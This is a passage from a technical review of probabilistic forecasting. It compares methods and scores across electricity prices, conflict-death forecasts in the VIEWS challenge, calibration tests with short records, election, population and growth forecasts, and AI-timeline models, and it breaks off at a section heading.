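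Drift in the data puts methods that reuse past outcomes at a disadvantage. In *Probabilistic water demand forecasting using quantile regression algorithms* (2021), generalized random forests, boosted trees and quantile neural networks all did worse than two linear methods on urban water demand, probably because the data contained trends, which a forest cannot continue the way a linear model can.

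No method in the Iraqi test forecast sudden changes well. The average of seven models had one of its smallest errors in the forecasts made on 24 November 2024, but its error more than doubled a week later, when the heating season began abruptly.

The ranking also changes with the forecast horizon. Chronos-2 was significantly better than all 23 alternatives one day ahead. Over a week, it tied with the other two foundation models and the average of seven models. Over 30 days, two averages of several models did best.

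Intervals that suit one horizon can fail at another. When the deep network DeepAR used the weather data, its 80% intervals covered 78% of outcomes on the first day but only 52% on the thirtieth, because they did not widen enough. Intervals were too wide for a forecast that repeats the last observed value and assumes that errors accumulate like a random walk. Its 80% intervals covered 99% of outcomes over the 30 days.

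### When combining models helps

The three-model combination of British price forecasts had a CRPS 8% lower than the LSTM's, which was the best of any single model. In the Iraqi benchmark, averaging seven models gave no gain over Chronos-2 in the first week. Combining helps most when the models make their large errors in different cases. Of the QRF and the LSTM, one was better at price spikes and the other at ordinary hours. The leading models in the Iraqi benchmark had their high and low errors on the same homes, so averaging cancelled less of the error.

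Combining forecasts does not guarantee good coverage either. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a test on 2013 prices from the Nordic exchange Nord Pool in which the 90% intervals from quantile regression averaging covered only 80.9% of outcomes, while conformal intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3%. In the British test, the combination's coverage was already close to 90%, perhaps because its component models were well calibrated and the weights were updated weekly.

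### Why BMA, forests and simulations rarely compete

A simulation ensemble often supplies the raw forecasts that BMA or a QRF then corrects. Comparing the ensemble with the QRF can therefore mean comparing the same forecasts before and after correction.

The Hungarian solar forecasts are made in three stages. ECMWF's ensemble produces 51 weather forecasts. A physical model of each plant then converts each one into a power forecast, allowing for panel angle, panel temperature and cable losses. Finally, a statistical method corrects the 51 power forecasts. Mayer and colleagues correct only the power forecasts because earlier research found this more promising than correcting the weather forecasts first. A correction at the end can also offset errors in the plant model. Maia and colleagues' forecasts of electricity faults go through similar stages, ending with BMA.

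Studies that test BMA usually compare it with other ways of correcting an ensemble. *Comparison of the BMA and EMOS statistical methods* (Javanshiri, Fathi and Mohammadi, 2021) applied both methods to forecasts of daily rainfall one to three days ahead. *A comparison between raw EPS output, (modified) BMA and extended LR* (Schmeits and Kok) used 20 years of Dutch rainfall data to compare the raw ECMWF ensemble with BMA and a form of logistic regression.

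In the University of Washington temperature tests described earlier, BMA and EMOS had almost the same coverage and interval width, though the two tests covered different days.

Other comparisons have left out BMA. Taillardat and colleagues excluded it from their rainfall test because its usual version fits a gamma distribution to the cube root of the rainfall, which may not suit six-hour totals. Besher and colleagues tested 17 models in their survey, but not BMA or a QRF.

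A fair test would give every method the same information. Basic BMA uses only the members' forecasts of the quantity in question, while a QRF can also use other weather variables, the season and the location. If the QRF did better, the extra predictors might be the reason. Running it once with only the ensemble's forecasts of that quantity and once with all the predictors would separate the effect of the method from that of the extra information.

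### Reasons to distrust the rankings

Weak baselines make new methods look better than they are. The combined British forecast had a CRPS 67% lower than climatology, 21% lower than LEAR and 8% lower than the best single model. LEAR is a standard benchmark, but Agrawal and O'Sullivan deliberately gave it fewer inputs than the other models, so part of the 21% gap probably comes from the difference in inputs rather than in method.

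A method's rank can also depend on tuning. In Neupane's benchmark, automatic tuning reduced the validation error of LightGBM, another decision-tree method, by 4.6%, about the size of the CRPS gap between the LSTM and the QRF on British prices. Even after tuning, LightGBM had a worse CRPS than XGBoost, which used fixed settings. Besher and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, which treats the models alike but may disadvantage those that need careful tuning.

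Small differences in average CRPS can easily be due to chance. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, and a rival forecast is the same distribution shifted up by a fifth of a standard deviation. The rival's expected CRPS is 2% worse, but its average CRPS over 100 independent cases would still be better than the true distribution's about 16% of the time. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) repeatedly resamples its test cases to count how often a network beats the true distribution, and advises caution in interpreting differences in average CRPS, especially with small samples.

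On British prices, the LSTM's 4.4% lead over the QRF was not statistically significant, but the 1.8% gain from adding LEAR was (p = 0.005). The combinations with and without LEAR produce very similar forecasts, so the difference between their daily scores varies much less and the test can detect a smaller gain. Agrawal and O'Sullivan used the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares two forecasts' scores day by day and allows for the dependence between successive days.

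Some tests are too short to support a ranking. For one of their three datasets, Besher and colleagues forecast the last 12 months of a series of airline passenger numbers, from a single starting date. TimesFM-2.5 did best, and its intervals contained 11 of the 12 outcomes. If the months were independent, intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes would contain at least 11 of 12 about 27% of the time. The series is also a common textbook example, so it may have been in a pretrained network's training data. That is much less likely for the Iraqi data, which became public only in May 2026. Besher and colleagues describe their results as illustrative.

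The best method by average score can also differ from the best by rank, because a large advantage in a few places can decide an average. On daily COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces, a network called GCEN had the best average CRPS, but Chronos-2 ranked better across the provinces.

Both electricity studies calculate the CRPS from a small set of quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95 for the British prices and from 0.1 to 0.9 for the Iraqi homes. Errors outside these ranges barely affect the scores, so a method with a badly wrong 0.99 quantile could still rank first.

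Rankings may not carry over to another year. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a test on British prices from 2022 in which a linear quantile regression did better than an LSTM, with a CRPS of 10.95 against 16.78, the reverse of the order they found for 2025. The two tests differed in period, inputs and network design, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

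## How well do the methods forecast deaths in armed conflict?

Deaths in armed conflict are hard for any method to forecast. In the records that Hegre and colleagues use, most country-months have no deaths but a few have thousands, and new wars can begin where there has been little recent violence. The data are also imperfect because death counts come mostly from news reports, which cover some places much better than others (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*). Researchers know many conditions that raise the risk of war, but none that make it certain, so very similar countries can have very different outcomes.

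### The VIEWS challenge

In 2023, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) invited researchers to forecast the number of deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program supplies the counts. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries, each with up to 1,000 samples for every month and place. Some entries cover every country. Others cover Africa and the Middle East in 13,110 grid cells, each half a degree on each side, or about 55 km near the equator.

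Teams forecast each calendar year from 2018 to 2023 using data through the previous October. They also forecast the "true future", July 2024 to June 2025, using data through April 2024. The forecasts look 3 to 14 months ahead. The true future is the stricter test, because the teams could see the outcomes for 2018 to 2023 while they designed their models. PRIO (2024), the Oslo peace research institute that helps run VIEWS, put all the forecasts on a public dashboard as the true-future period began.

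### Four simple forecasts

The organisers also scored four benchmarks for countries:

- **Always zero** forecasts no deaths anywhere.
- **Last observed value** draws from a Poisson distribution centred on the deaths in the last known month. A Poisson distribution for a large number is narrow, so this comes close to forecasting no change.
- **Own past 12 months** gives each of a country's last 12 monthly counts the same probability. It is climatology with a one-year memory, and the organisers call it "conflictology".
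- **World's past 20 years** draws from the monthly records of all countries, so every country gets the same forecast.

The table gives their average CRPS, in deaths per country-month.

| Year | Always zero | Last observed value | Own past 12 months | World's past 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.13 | 20.17 | 14.48 | 23.58 |
| 2019 | 23.02 | 9.48 | 9.15 | 22.46 |
| 2020 | 32.04 | 23.70 | 21.34 | 31.42 |
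| 2021 | 87.34 | 85.61 | 76.85 | 86.63 |
| 2022 | 120.97 | 131.02 | 124.00 | 120.25 |
| 2023 | 53.54 | 678.96 | 50.36 | 52.72 |
| All years | 56.84 | 158.16 | 49.36 | 56.17 |

The 12-month history does well because both war and peace tend to last. A country at peace gets 12 zeros, and a country at war gets a range that reflects how much its death toll has recently varied. The draws from the world's past 20 years should have roughly the right frequencies across all countries, but they give a country at peace the same forecast as one at war, so they score barely better than always forecasting zero.

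Repeating the last observed value identifies the countries at war, but it relies on a single month to predict the next year. This benchmark's forecast for 2023 repeated the values from October 2022. The grid-level errors that Mittermaier and colleagues report for the same benchmark imply that about 120,000 deaths were recorded in a single cell that month. The cell is almost certainly in Ethiopia, where a truce in early November 2022 ended the war in the Tigray region, but the benchmark still forecast about 120,000 deaths there for every month of 2023.

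The 12-month history included the same figure, but with a probability of one in twelve. If the other 11 values and the outcome were all zero, the history's CRPS would be 120,000/144, or about 830, compared with about 120,000 for the last observed value. That one year accounts for 72% of the last-value benchmark's total score.

The 12-month history forecasts new wars poorly. Its forecasts for 2022 used data up to October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and did slightly worse than always forecasting zero deaths.

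### Why a few wars decide the averages

For a forecast of zero, the CRPS equals the number of deaths, so the "always zero" column also shows the average monthly deaths per country. The years 2021 to 2023 account for 77% of the six-year total. According to Hegre and colleagues, nine of the ten highest individual CRPS values come from Ethiopia and Ukraine.

These wars make the difference between the benchmarks look much smaller in the six-year average. The 12-month history beat always forecasting zero by 13% over all six years, but by 40%, 60% and 33% in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Mittermaier and colleagues found the same effect at the grid level, where their model's CRPS for each year had a correlation of 0.99998 with that year's deaths. An entry's average score therefore depends more on how many people died than on how good the forecast was, and only comparisons within the same year are of much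 use.

The binned log score is less sensitive to the size of a war. With 1,000 samples plus one imaginary sample in each of the 11 bins, a forecast of zero has a score of

−log₂(1,001/1,011) = 0.014

if nobody dies, and

−log₂(1/1,011) = 9.98

if anyone does, whether the toll is one death or 10,000. The average for always forecasting zero therefore depends only on how often deaths occur. At the country level it is 1.59, which means that about 16% of country-months in the test years had deaths. The 12-month history scores 0.65, so by this measure its advantage is much larger than the CRPS suggests. The CRPS mainly reflects how many deaths a forecast missed, and the binned log score reflects how often the outcome was a surprise.

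Deaths were spread just as unevenly across countries in the true-future window. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents another conflict model, lists 57,166 deaths in Ukraine from August 2024 to July 2025, more than three times as many as in any other country. Its totals probably include deaths from fighting between criminal groups as well as from state-based conflict, since it lists 10,029 in Mexico.

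### Did any entry beat the 12-month history?

In February 2025, partway through the true-future window, PRIO reported that the 12-month history led the rankings for both countries and grid cells. At the country level, a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius and a Bayesian regression for counts by Brandt followed closely. At the grid level, the tree-based models of Mittermaier and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came closest to it.

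The organisers added this benchmark later, on the advice of the scoring committee, and use it only for comparison. One team, Drauz and Becker, had built its entry on the same idea from the beginning.

Mittermaier and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that their models ranked first among all contributions at the grid level in the VIEWS team's evaluation of the true future. They give no scores for that window, and ranking first among the contributions doesn't show that the models beat the benchmark. The organisers planned to publish the full evaluation in a second article in autumn 2025, but it doesn't appear to have come out. No published final result shows that any entry beat the 12-month history at the country level.

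### Forecasting with states of war and peace

The Markov model that ranked second at the country level is a form of simulation ensemble. It assigns each country a state, such as peace or war, and estimates the probability of moving from each state to every other one. It then simulates many paths through the states and draws each month's death count from the distribution for that month's state.

Suppose that each month a country at peace has a 2% chance of going to war and a country at war has a 10% chance of returning to peace. After 12 months, a country that starts at peace has a 13% chance of being at war, and one that starts at war has a 35% chance. This model can forecast war in a country that has just had a peaceful year, which a forecast based only on the country's past 12 months cannot do.

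Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* that the uncertainty estimates of such models are sensitive to wrong assumptions. In the two-state example, the chance of war depends only on the current state, so it is the same one month after a truce as after 50 years of peace.

One tested version of conformal prediction needs only one country's history. A Markov model gives two histories the same probability if they start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of month-to-month transition. For example, suppose a history is P W W P P W P, where P is a month of peace and W is a month of war. Cutting it into blocks that each begin with P and swapping the first two gives P P W W P W P, which has the same transitions in a different order. The method adds each possible future to the history and checks how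 unusual the result is compared with its rearranged versions. The 90% prediction set leaves out the futures that are too unusual.

Many countries have no war in the record, and neither approach works well for them. The Markov model estimates the chance of war as the number of past outbreaks divided by the number of peaceful months. For these countries, that is zero, so the model rules out war. The conformal method has no past months of war to rearrange, and its 90% set includes a future that ends in the country's first month of war nine times out of ten, however unlikely that future is.

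### A hurdle model built from trees

Mittermaier and colleagues use a hurdle model, which first forecasts whether there will be any deaths and then how many. If π is the probability of any deaths, and G is the CDF of the number of deaths when there are some, the CDF of the whole forecast is

F(y) = (1 − π) + π G(y)

for any y of zero or more. If π is 10%, the 0.95 quantile of the whole forecast is the median of G. If π is 4%, the 0.95 quantile is zero, so the 90% prediction interval contains only zero, however deadly an outbreak would be. As with country A in the first section, the risk is visible only further out in the tail.

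Outbreaks and their severity are modeled separately because they may have different causes, and because reporting errors affect the record of events differently from the record of deaths. The split also keeps the zeros from dominating the severity model, which is trained only on cases with deaths.

The forecast takes three steps:

1. **Estimate π.** A random forest or XGBoost, which grows its trees one after another to correct earlier errors, gives the probability of any deaths. The tuning score ignores correctly forecast zeros.
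2. **Estimate G.** The program chooses among a quantile regression forest (QRF), a distributional random forest and NGBoost. NGBoost also grows trees in sequence, but it uses them to set the parameters of a chosen distribution, here a log-normal curve.
3. **Fill the 1,000 samples.** If π is 4%, the program draws 40 values from G and sets the other 960 to zero.

A common alternative to the third step multiplies each value from G by π. A 4% chance of 25 deaths would then become a certain forecast of one death, which hides the risk of 25. Mittermaier and colleagues found that this method did worse.

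They fitted separate models for each forecast range from three to 14 months and chose the method each time by cross-validation. NGBoost was chosen in 75% of cases, and the QRF and the distributional forest only occasionally. The shortage of violent cases may explain this, since fewer than 0.4% of the roughly 4.4 million cell-months in the tuning data, or about 17,500, had any deaths. A log-normal curve has only two parameters to estimate for each case, while a forest has to build the whole distribution from similar past cases.

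Mittermaier and colleagues also divided the map into six regions and fitted separate models to each. These did slightly worse than one model for the whole area. Choosing whichever did better in each region, the regional or the whole-area model, did about as well as using the whole-area model everywhere.

### The scores by grid cell

The table compares the CRPS of the single hurdle model with three benchmarks. One benchmark uses the past 12 months of data from both the cell and its eight neighbours.

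| Year | Always zero | Cell's past 12 months | Cell and neighbours | Hurdle model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.130 |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.123 | 0.118 |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.131 | 1.127 |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.250 | 0.215 |

The hurdle model had the best CRPS every year. It beat the best benchmark by 2.6% over the six years combined, with yearly leads ranging from 0.3% in 2022 to 10% in 2018. On the interval score, the benchmark based on the cell's past 12 months did slightly better than the hurdle model in 2021.

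A cell's own history is a much weaker benchmark than a country's. In four of the six years, it did worse than always forecasting zero, because fighting often moves from one cell to the next.

On the binned log score, the hurdle model was 26% to 31% better than always forecasting zero. Its advantage over the 12-month history depends on how the history's 12 samples are scored. Mittermaier and colleagues give the history a score of about 0.86, roughly ten times worse than their model's, while Hegre and colleagues give it 0.08 to 0.10 for the same years. If all 12 samples are zero, adding an imaginary sample to each of the 11 bins leaves only 13 of 23 samples at zero, so the forecast scores 0.82 even when nobody dies. Hegre and colleagues expand the 12 samples to 1,000 first, so the imaginary ones have little effect. Against their average of 0.09, the hurdle model's 0.077 is very roughly 15%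 better.

### What a small difference is worth

Mittermaier and colleagues' best model beat the best benchmark by an average CRPS of 0.007. Because this gain looks negligible, they ran a simulation to see what it means. They generated artificial deaths in the same share of cells as in the real test years, about 0.8% to 1.1%. The "perfect" forecast for each cell was a Poisson distribution centred on the outcome. They then made the forecasts worse by swapping some forecasts for violent cells with forecasts of zero from other cells, and by adding random errors of up to 50 deaths.

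In the simulation without the random errors, each ten-point fall in the share of violent cells forecast correctly raised the CRPS by 0.018 under the conditions of 2018 and by 0.027 under those of 2023. A gain of 0.007 thus corresponds to about three or four points, or roughly 45 to 50 more violent cell-months forecast correctly out of 1,300 to 1,700 in a year. This shows that the gain has a practical meaning, but the simulation doesn't test whether chance could have produced it. The model's lead on the CRPS in all six years is better evidence for Mittermaier and colleagues' conclusion that the gain is real. The artificial data also leave out tolls of 1,000 or more, so they are of little use for judging 2021 and 2022.

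Most of the improvement comes from places with violence. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked the hurdle model and five benchmarks by CRPS within each country and year. Across all countries, the hurdle model had the fifth-best average rank. Each year, at least 39 of the 80 countries had no deaths. The hurdle model came last in those countries because it always gives violence some probability, while the benchmarks usually tied for first by forecasting all zeros. In countries and years with deaths, the hurdle model had the best average rank on all three scores.

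The second comparison selects cases by their outcome, which can favour models that exaggerate the risk of many deaths (the forecaster's dilemma). But the hurdle model also leads in CRPS over all cases, including false alarms, so it does not simply exaggerate that risk.

### Where the forecasts still fail

The hurdle model is better at forecasting where people will die than when. Its distributions for a cell change little from month to month, while deaths come in bursts. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the samples for 2018 were zero, yet a significant number of people died. Even a calibrated forecast has some misses like this. If 150,000 cell-months each had a 0.3% chance of deaths, we would expect deaths in about 450 of them.

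The growth in violence is harder to allow for. Deaths occurred in fewer than 0.4% of cell-months from 1990 to 2017, but the share was at least twice that in the test years. A model fitted to the earlier frequency will tend to give violence too low a probability unless its other predictors make up the difference.

Similarly, the forecasts that VIEWS publishes outside the challenge usually err on the conservative side, according to ReliefWeb (2025). The projection for Ukraine in 2026 was below the 59,600 deaths already recorded for 2025, though it allowed for the possibility that the war might end. The projected toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled in one month.

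### Combining the forecasts

Political scientists were averaging forecasts long before the challenge. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, 2012) applied the weather forecasters' version of Bayesian model averaging (BMA) to political forecasting, weighting each model by its performance over a validation period. The combined forecasts were more accurate than the individual models for insurgencies around the Pacific Rim, vote shares in US presidential elections and the votes of Supreme Court justices.

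*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes an earlier VIEWS competition in which 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Most entries did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, because even the sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry, which is easier than beating the best one.

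For the 2023/24 challenge, the organisers plan to draw samples from all the entries, weighting each in inverse proportion to its CRPS on the test years. They also plan to try using only the best entries, and to train forests to weight the entries differently from case to case, a form of stacking. No results appear to have been published.

Weights of this kind would barely distinguish good entries from bad ones, because the same few wars add almost the same amount to every entry's score. With the grid-level scores for 2018 to 2023, the hurdle model would get a weight of 50.7%, and a model that always forecasts zero would get 49.3%. Stacking scores the combined forecast instead, but if it used the CRPS, a few months in Ethiopia and Ukraine could still largely determine the weights.

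## What can be known about calibration when there are few or no outcomes to check?

Calibration checks compare forecasts with outcomes, so a short record can reveal only large faults. Suppose a forecaster has issued 20 intervals at the 90% level, the outcomes are independent, and we reject the intervals if five or more outcomes fall outside them. If the true coverage is 90%, we wrongly reject the intervals 4% of the time. If it is 80%, so that misses are twice as common as stated, we detect the fault only 37% of the time.

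| Outcomes | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 90% | If 80% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1% | 12% | 83% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 37% | 99% |
| 50 | 10 | 2% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Twenty outcomes are enough to detect intervals that cover only half as many outcomes as they should. Intervals that are too wide are harder to detect, because even correct 90% intervals have a 12% chance of containing all 20 outcomes. Errors in the tails are also hard to detect, because 99% intervals that really cover 95% will show no misses in 20 outcomes 36% of the time.

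Counting misses ignores the size of each error. If the errors are normal, a test on their variance detects the 80% intervals about 52% of the time with 20 outcomes, but a forecaster can hardly check that assumption with so few outcomes.

### When outcomes are not independent

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the 20 outcomes come from four years, with five countries in each, and that a global shock makes all five intervals hit or miss together, so the forecaster in effect has only four outcomes. One bad year then produces five misses, and the rule rejects correct 90% intervals 34% of the time. Requiring two bad years brings this back to 5%, but the test then detects intervals whose true coverage is 80% only 18% of the time.

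Long forecasts have the same problem because they overlap. If someone makes a ten-year growth forecast every year for 20 years, successive forecasts share nine of their ten years. The 20 outcomes span 29 years, or about three separate decades.

### Testing as outcomes arrive

People also tend to check a forecast's record each time a new outcome arrives. An ordinary test is designed for one look at a date fixed in advance, so repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm. E-values avoid this. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated.

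A sceptic can test a set of 90% intervals by betting against them, starting with $1. Each miss doubles the money and each hit reduces it by a ninth. If the intervals are correct, the expected value of each dollar after one outcome is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the sceptic cannot profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone looks, so reaching $20 is grounds for rejecting the intervals at the 5% level.

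With this bet, the sceptic has about $28 after seven misses in 20 outcomes but only $5.50 after five, although the one-look test would have rejected calibration after five misses. If the true coverage is 80%, the sceptic needs about 75 outcomes on average to reach $20. In simulations in Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, e-values for the probability integral transform (PIT) had power competitive with that of existing tests.

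Overlapping forecasts need a correction. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) splits the record into separate sequences, so that ten-year forecasts issued in 2001, 2011 and 2021 fall in the same sequence, and then averages the sequences' e-values. With ten sequences, the e-value needed to reject calibration rises from 20 to about 125. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) also describes an alternative that multiplies each e-value by a correction factor. E-values let a forecaster stop testing at any time, but they don't add information to a short record.

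### US presidential elections

Forecasters have published win probabilities for only a few US presidential elections. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that elections are independent and that skill never changes, which makes the task easier than it really is. The table shows when the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

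| Share of winners the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight called three of its four most recent elections correctly, which matches the 75% row. Telling two good forecasters apart takes much longer than telling a good one from one who always states 50%. If the true chance of a win is always 89%, a forecaster who always states 89% needs 28 years to be reliably ahead of one who always states 50%, but 2,588 years for one who always states 85%.

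Each election also produces results for 50 states and the District of Columbia, but polling errors tend to go the same way in many states. If a forecast's successes in any two places have a correlation of ρ, the variance of its measured accuracy over N places and T elections is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single place. More places shrink only the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, the 51 contests are worth about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of extra contests could raise that above five. Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model and treated that model as the truth. Even so, separating it from three rival forecasts by their state-level Brier scores took 17 to 22 elections, or 68 to 88 years.

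The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecast, replied that the comparison with a coin flip ignores the margin of victory. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he argues that forecasts based on the economy and incumbency correctly showed clear favourites in 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, when a coin flip would have been absurd. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight also asked for scores based on vote share, and suggested a tougher benchmark, such as each state's previous result. Grimmer and colleagues answered that even a forecaster who is right 85% of the time would need 48 years.

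Scoring vote shares reduces the number of elections needed to distinguish a skilled forecaster from climatology, but the reduction depends on how close elections are. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If vote shares vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the forecaster's log score beats climatology's by an average of log(5/2), or 0.92, per election, and the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 in the forecaster's favor after three or four elections. If vote shares vary by only 2.8 points, the forecaster picks the winner 75% of the time and needs about nine elections to reach the same odds, compared with about 16 if only the win probabilities are scored.

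Vote shares are much less useful for choosing between good forecasts. If two forecasts have the same center, but one states a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of the correct 2, it takes about 70 elections to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct one. Gelman accepts this part of the argument and says that past accuracy cannot settle which of the reasonable forecasts is best.

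The way a forecast changes over time can be checked without any outcomes. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) points out that a sound probability should be a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. If a calibrated forecast gives a candidate a 90% chance, the probability that the forecast later falls to 10% is at most one in nine. A model that makes such swings more often than that is faulty. But a forecast fixed at 50% would pass, so the check can expose overreaction to news but can't establish calibration.

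### Population to 2100 and beyond

Population forecasts have the best record among forecasts that look decades ahead, partly because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. The United Nations long published a single central projection with high and low variants, which assumed half a child more or fewer per woman and had no probabilities attached. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, replaced the variants with a simulation ensemble:

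1. Fit a curve to the decline in each country's fertility. Most countries have at most 12 five-year data points, so the model assumes that their curves are variations on a common pattern.
2. Fit similar curves to gains in life expectancy.
3. Draw 2,000 possible paths of fertility and life expectancy for each country.
4. Run each path through the standard accounting, which adds births and immigrants and subtracts deaths and emigrants, age group by age group.

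Raftery and colleagues' 80% interval for Egypt's population in 2100 ran from 96 to 184 million. To test their method, they fitted it to data for 1950–1990 and forecast 1990–2010 for 159 countries. The intervals for 1990–2010 were reasonably well calibrated.

A 20-year test says little about the assumption that matters most by 2100, which is what happens after fertility has fallen. The 2014 model lets fertility f drift back towards 2.1 children per woman, about the level that keeps a population stable:

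next f = 2.1 + 0.89 × (current f − 2.1) + random shock

Each step is five years, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10. The 0.89 comes from 54 observations in 21 countries, 19 of them European. Under this equation, a country that now has 1.3 children per woman is expected to have 1.85 after 50 years. If the long-run level were 1.6 instead of 2.1, the expected figure would be 1.51. The paper also discusses a modification for people who doubt the assumed recovery.

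Later data have raised the forecast chance that world population peaks this century from about 30% to 80% in a decade, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Its central projection peaks at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. This change doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecast that starts at 30% can have up to a 37.5% chance of reaching 80% at some point.

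Forecasters still disagree about whether fertility will recover. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projected that world population would peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. According to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), they put the peak at 9.0 billion people and found a downward fertility trend in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of stabilisation in any.

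Some probabilistic population forecasts are now old enough to score. Alho and Keilman (2026) checked a forecast for Norway for 2003–2023 and found that its distributions for net migration were systematically less accurate than those for births or deaths (*Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*). In a separate evaluation, Keilman found that forecasts of total population did well for the Netherlands and Norway but badly for France, where the estimate of the starting population was wrong. The UN's projections did not include probabilities for migration until 2024.

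*Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extends the UN method to 2300, because estimates of the damage from carbon emissions need forecasts that long. It combines the statistical model with expert judgement. *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections* finds that world population will probably stabilise in the 22nd century and decline in the 23rd, but no backtest can check forecasts that far ahead.

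### A century of economic growth

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, use data for 1900–2017 to forecast income per person in 113 countries over the next 50 and 100 years. They first remove fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, because these are little help in forecasting the next century. This reduces a country's full 118-year record to 17 numbers. Their model then splits each country's income into a growth path shared by the whole world and the country's gap from that path. Countries in the same group, such as the English-speaking ones, can have related gaps.

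How fast the gaps close is very uncertain. The 90% interval for their half-life, pooled across countries, runs from 78 to 502 years. After a century, a country would on average still have 41% of its original gap if the half-life were 78 years, and 87% if it were 502 years. Sharing information between countries makes the forecasts narrower than forecasting each country separately, but Müller and colleagues still report very wide uncertainty at 100 years.

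Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, compared a statistical method of this kind with a survey of experts. In their main results, growth in world income per person for 2010–2100 has a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If growth is normally distributed, the 90% interval for income in 2100 runs from 1.3 to 32 times its 2010 level. The standard deviation of growth is about twice that in the illustrative simulation described earlier, over the same period.

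The 118 years of data contain only one non-overlapping 100-year period, so nobody can backtest 100-year intervals. In *Measuring Uncertainty About Long-Run Prediction*, Mueller and Watson build intervals for average growth over 10 to 75 years that keep their stated coverage under many assumptions about the economy, including slow changes in trend growth. The guarantee holds in large samples, but a century of data is a small sample for a 75-year forecast.

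### When AI reaches a given capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates when AI will reach milestones such as an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model relies on time horizons, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the system completes with a success rate of about 50%.

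No backtest of the arrival date is possible, and the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the time horizon doubles in the next six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, ten doublings take 60 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 39 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. After the first three doublings the two curves are less than two months apart, so a short record barely distinguishes them. Critics of the group's April 2025 model objected to its use of a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding about three to five years later, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less along the way.

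*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the latest revision, adds methods based on revenue and on uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up work, and moves the forecast dates slightly earlier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses far fewer parameters, but describes their values as "basically educated guesses". One of them implies that AI software must improve by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to go from automating 50% of AI research tasks to automating 73%. Agreement between the two groups' dates would be weak evidence, since METR took some of its values from other timeline models.

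### Can imperfect models give probabilities at all?

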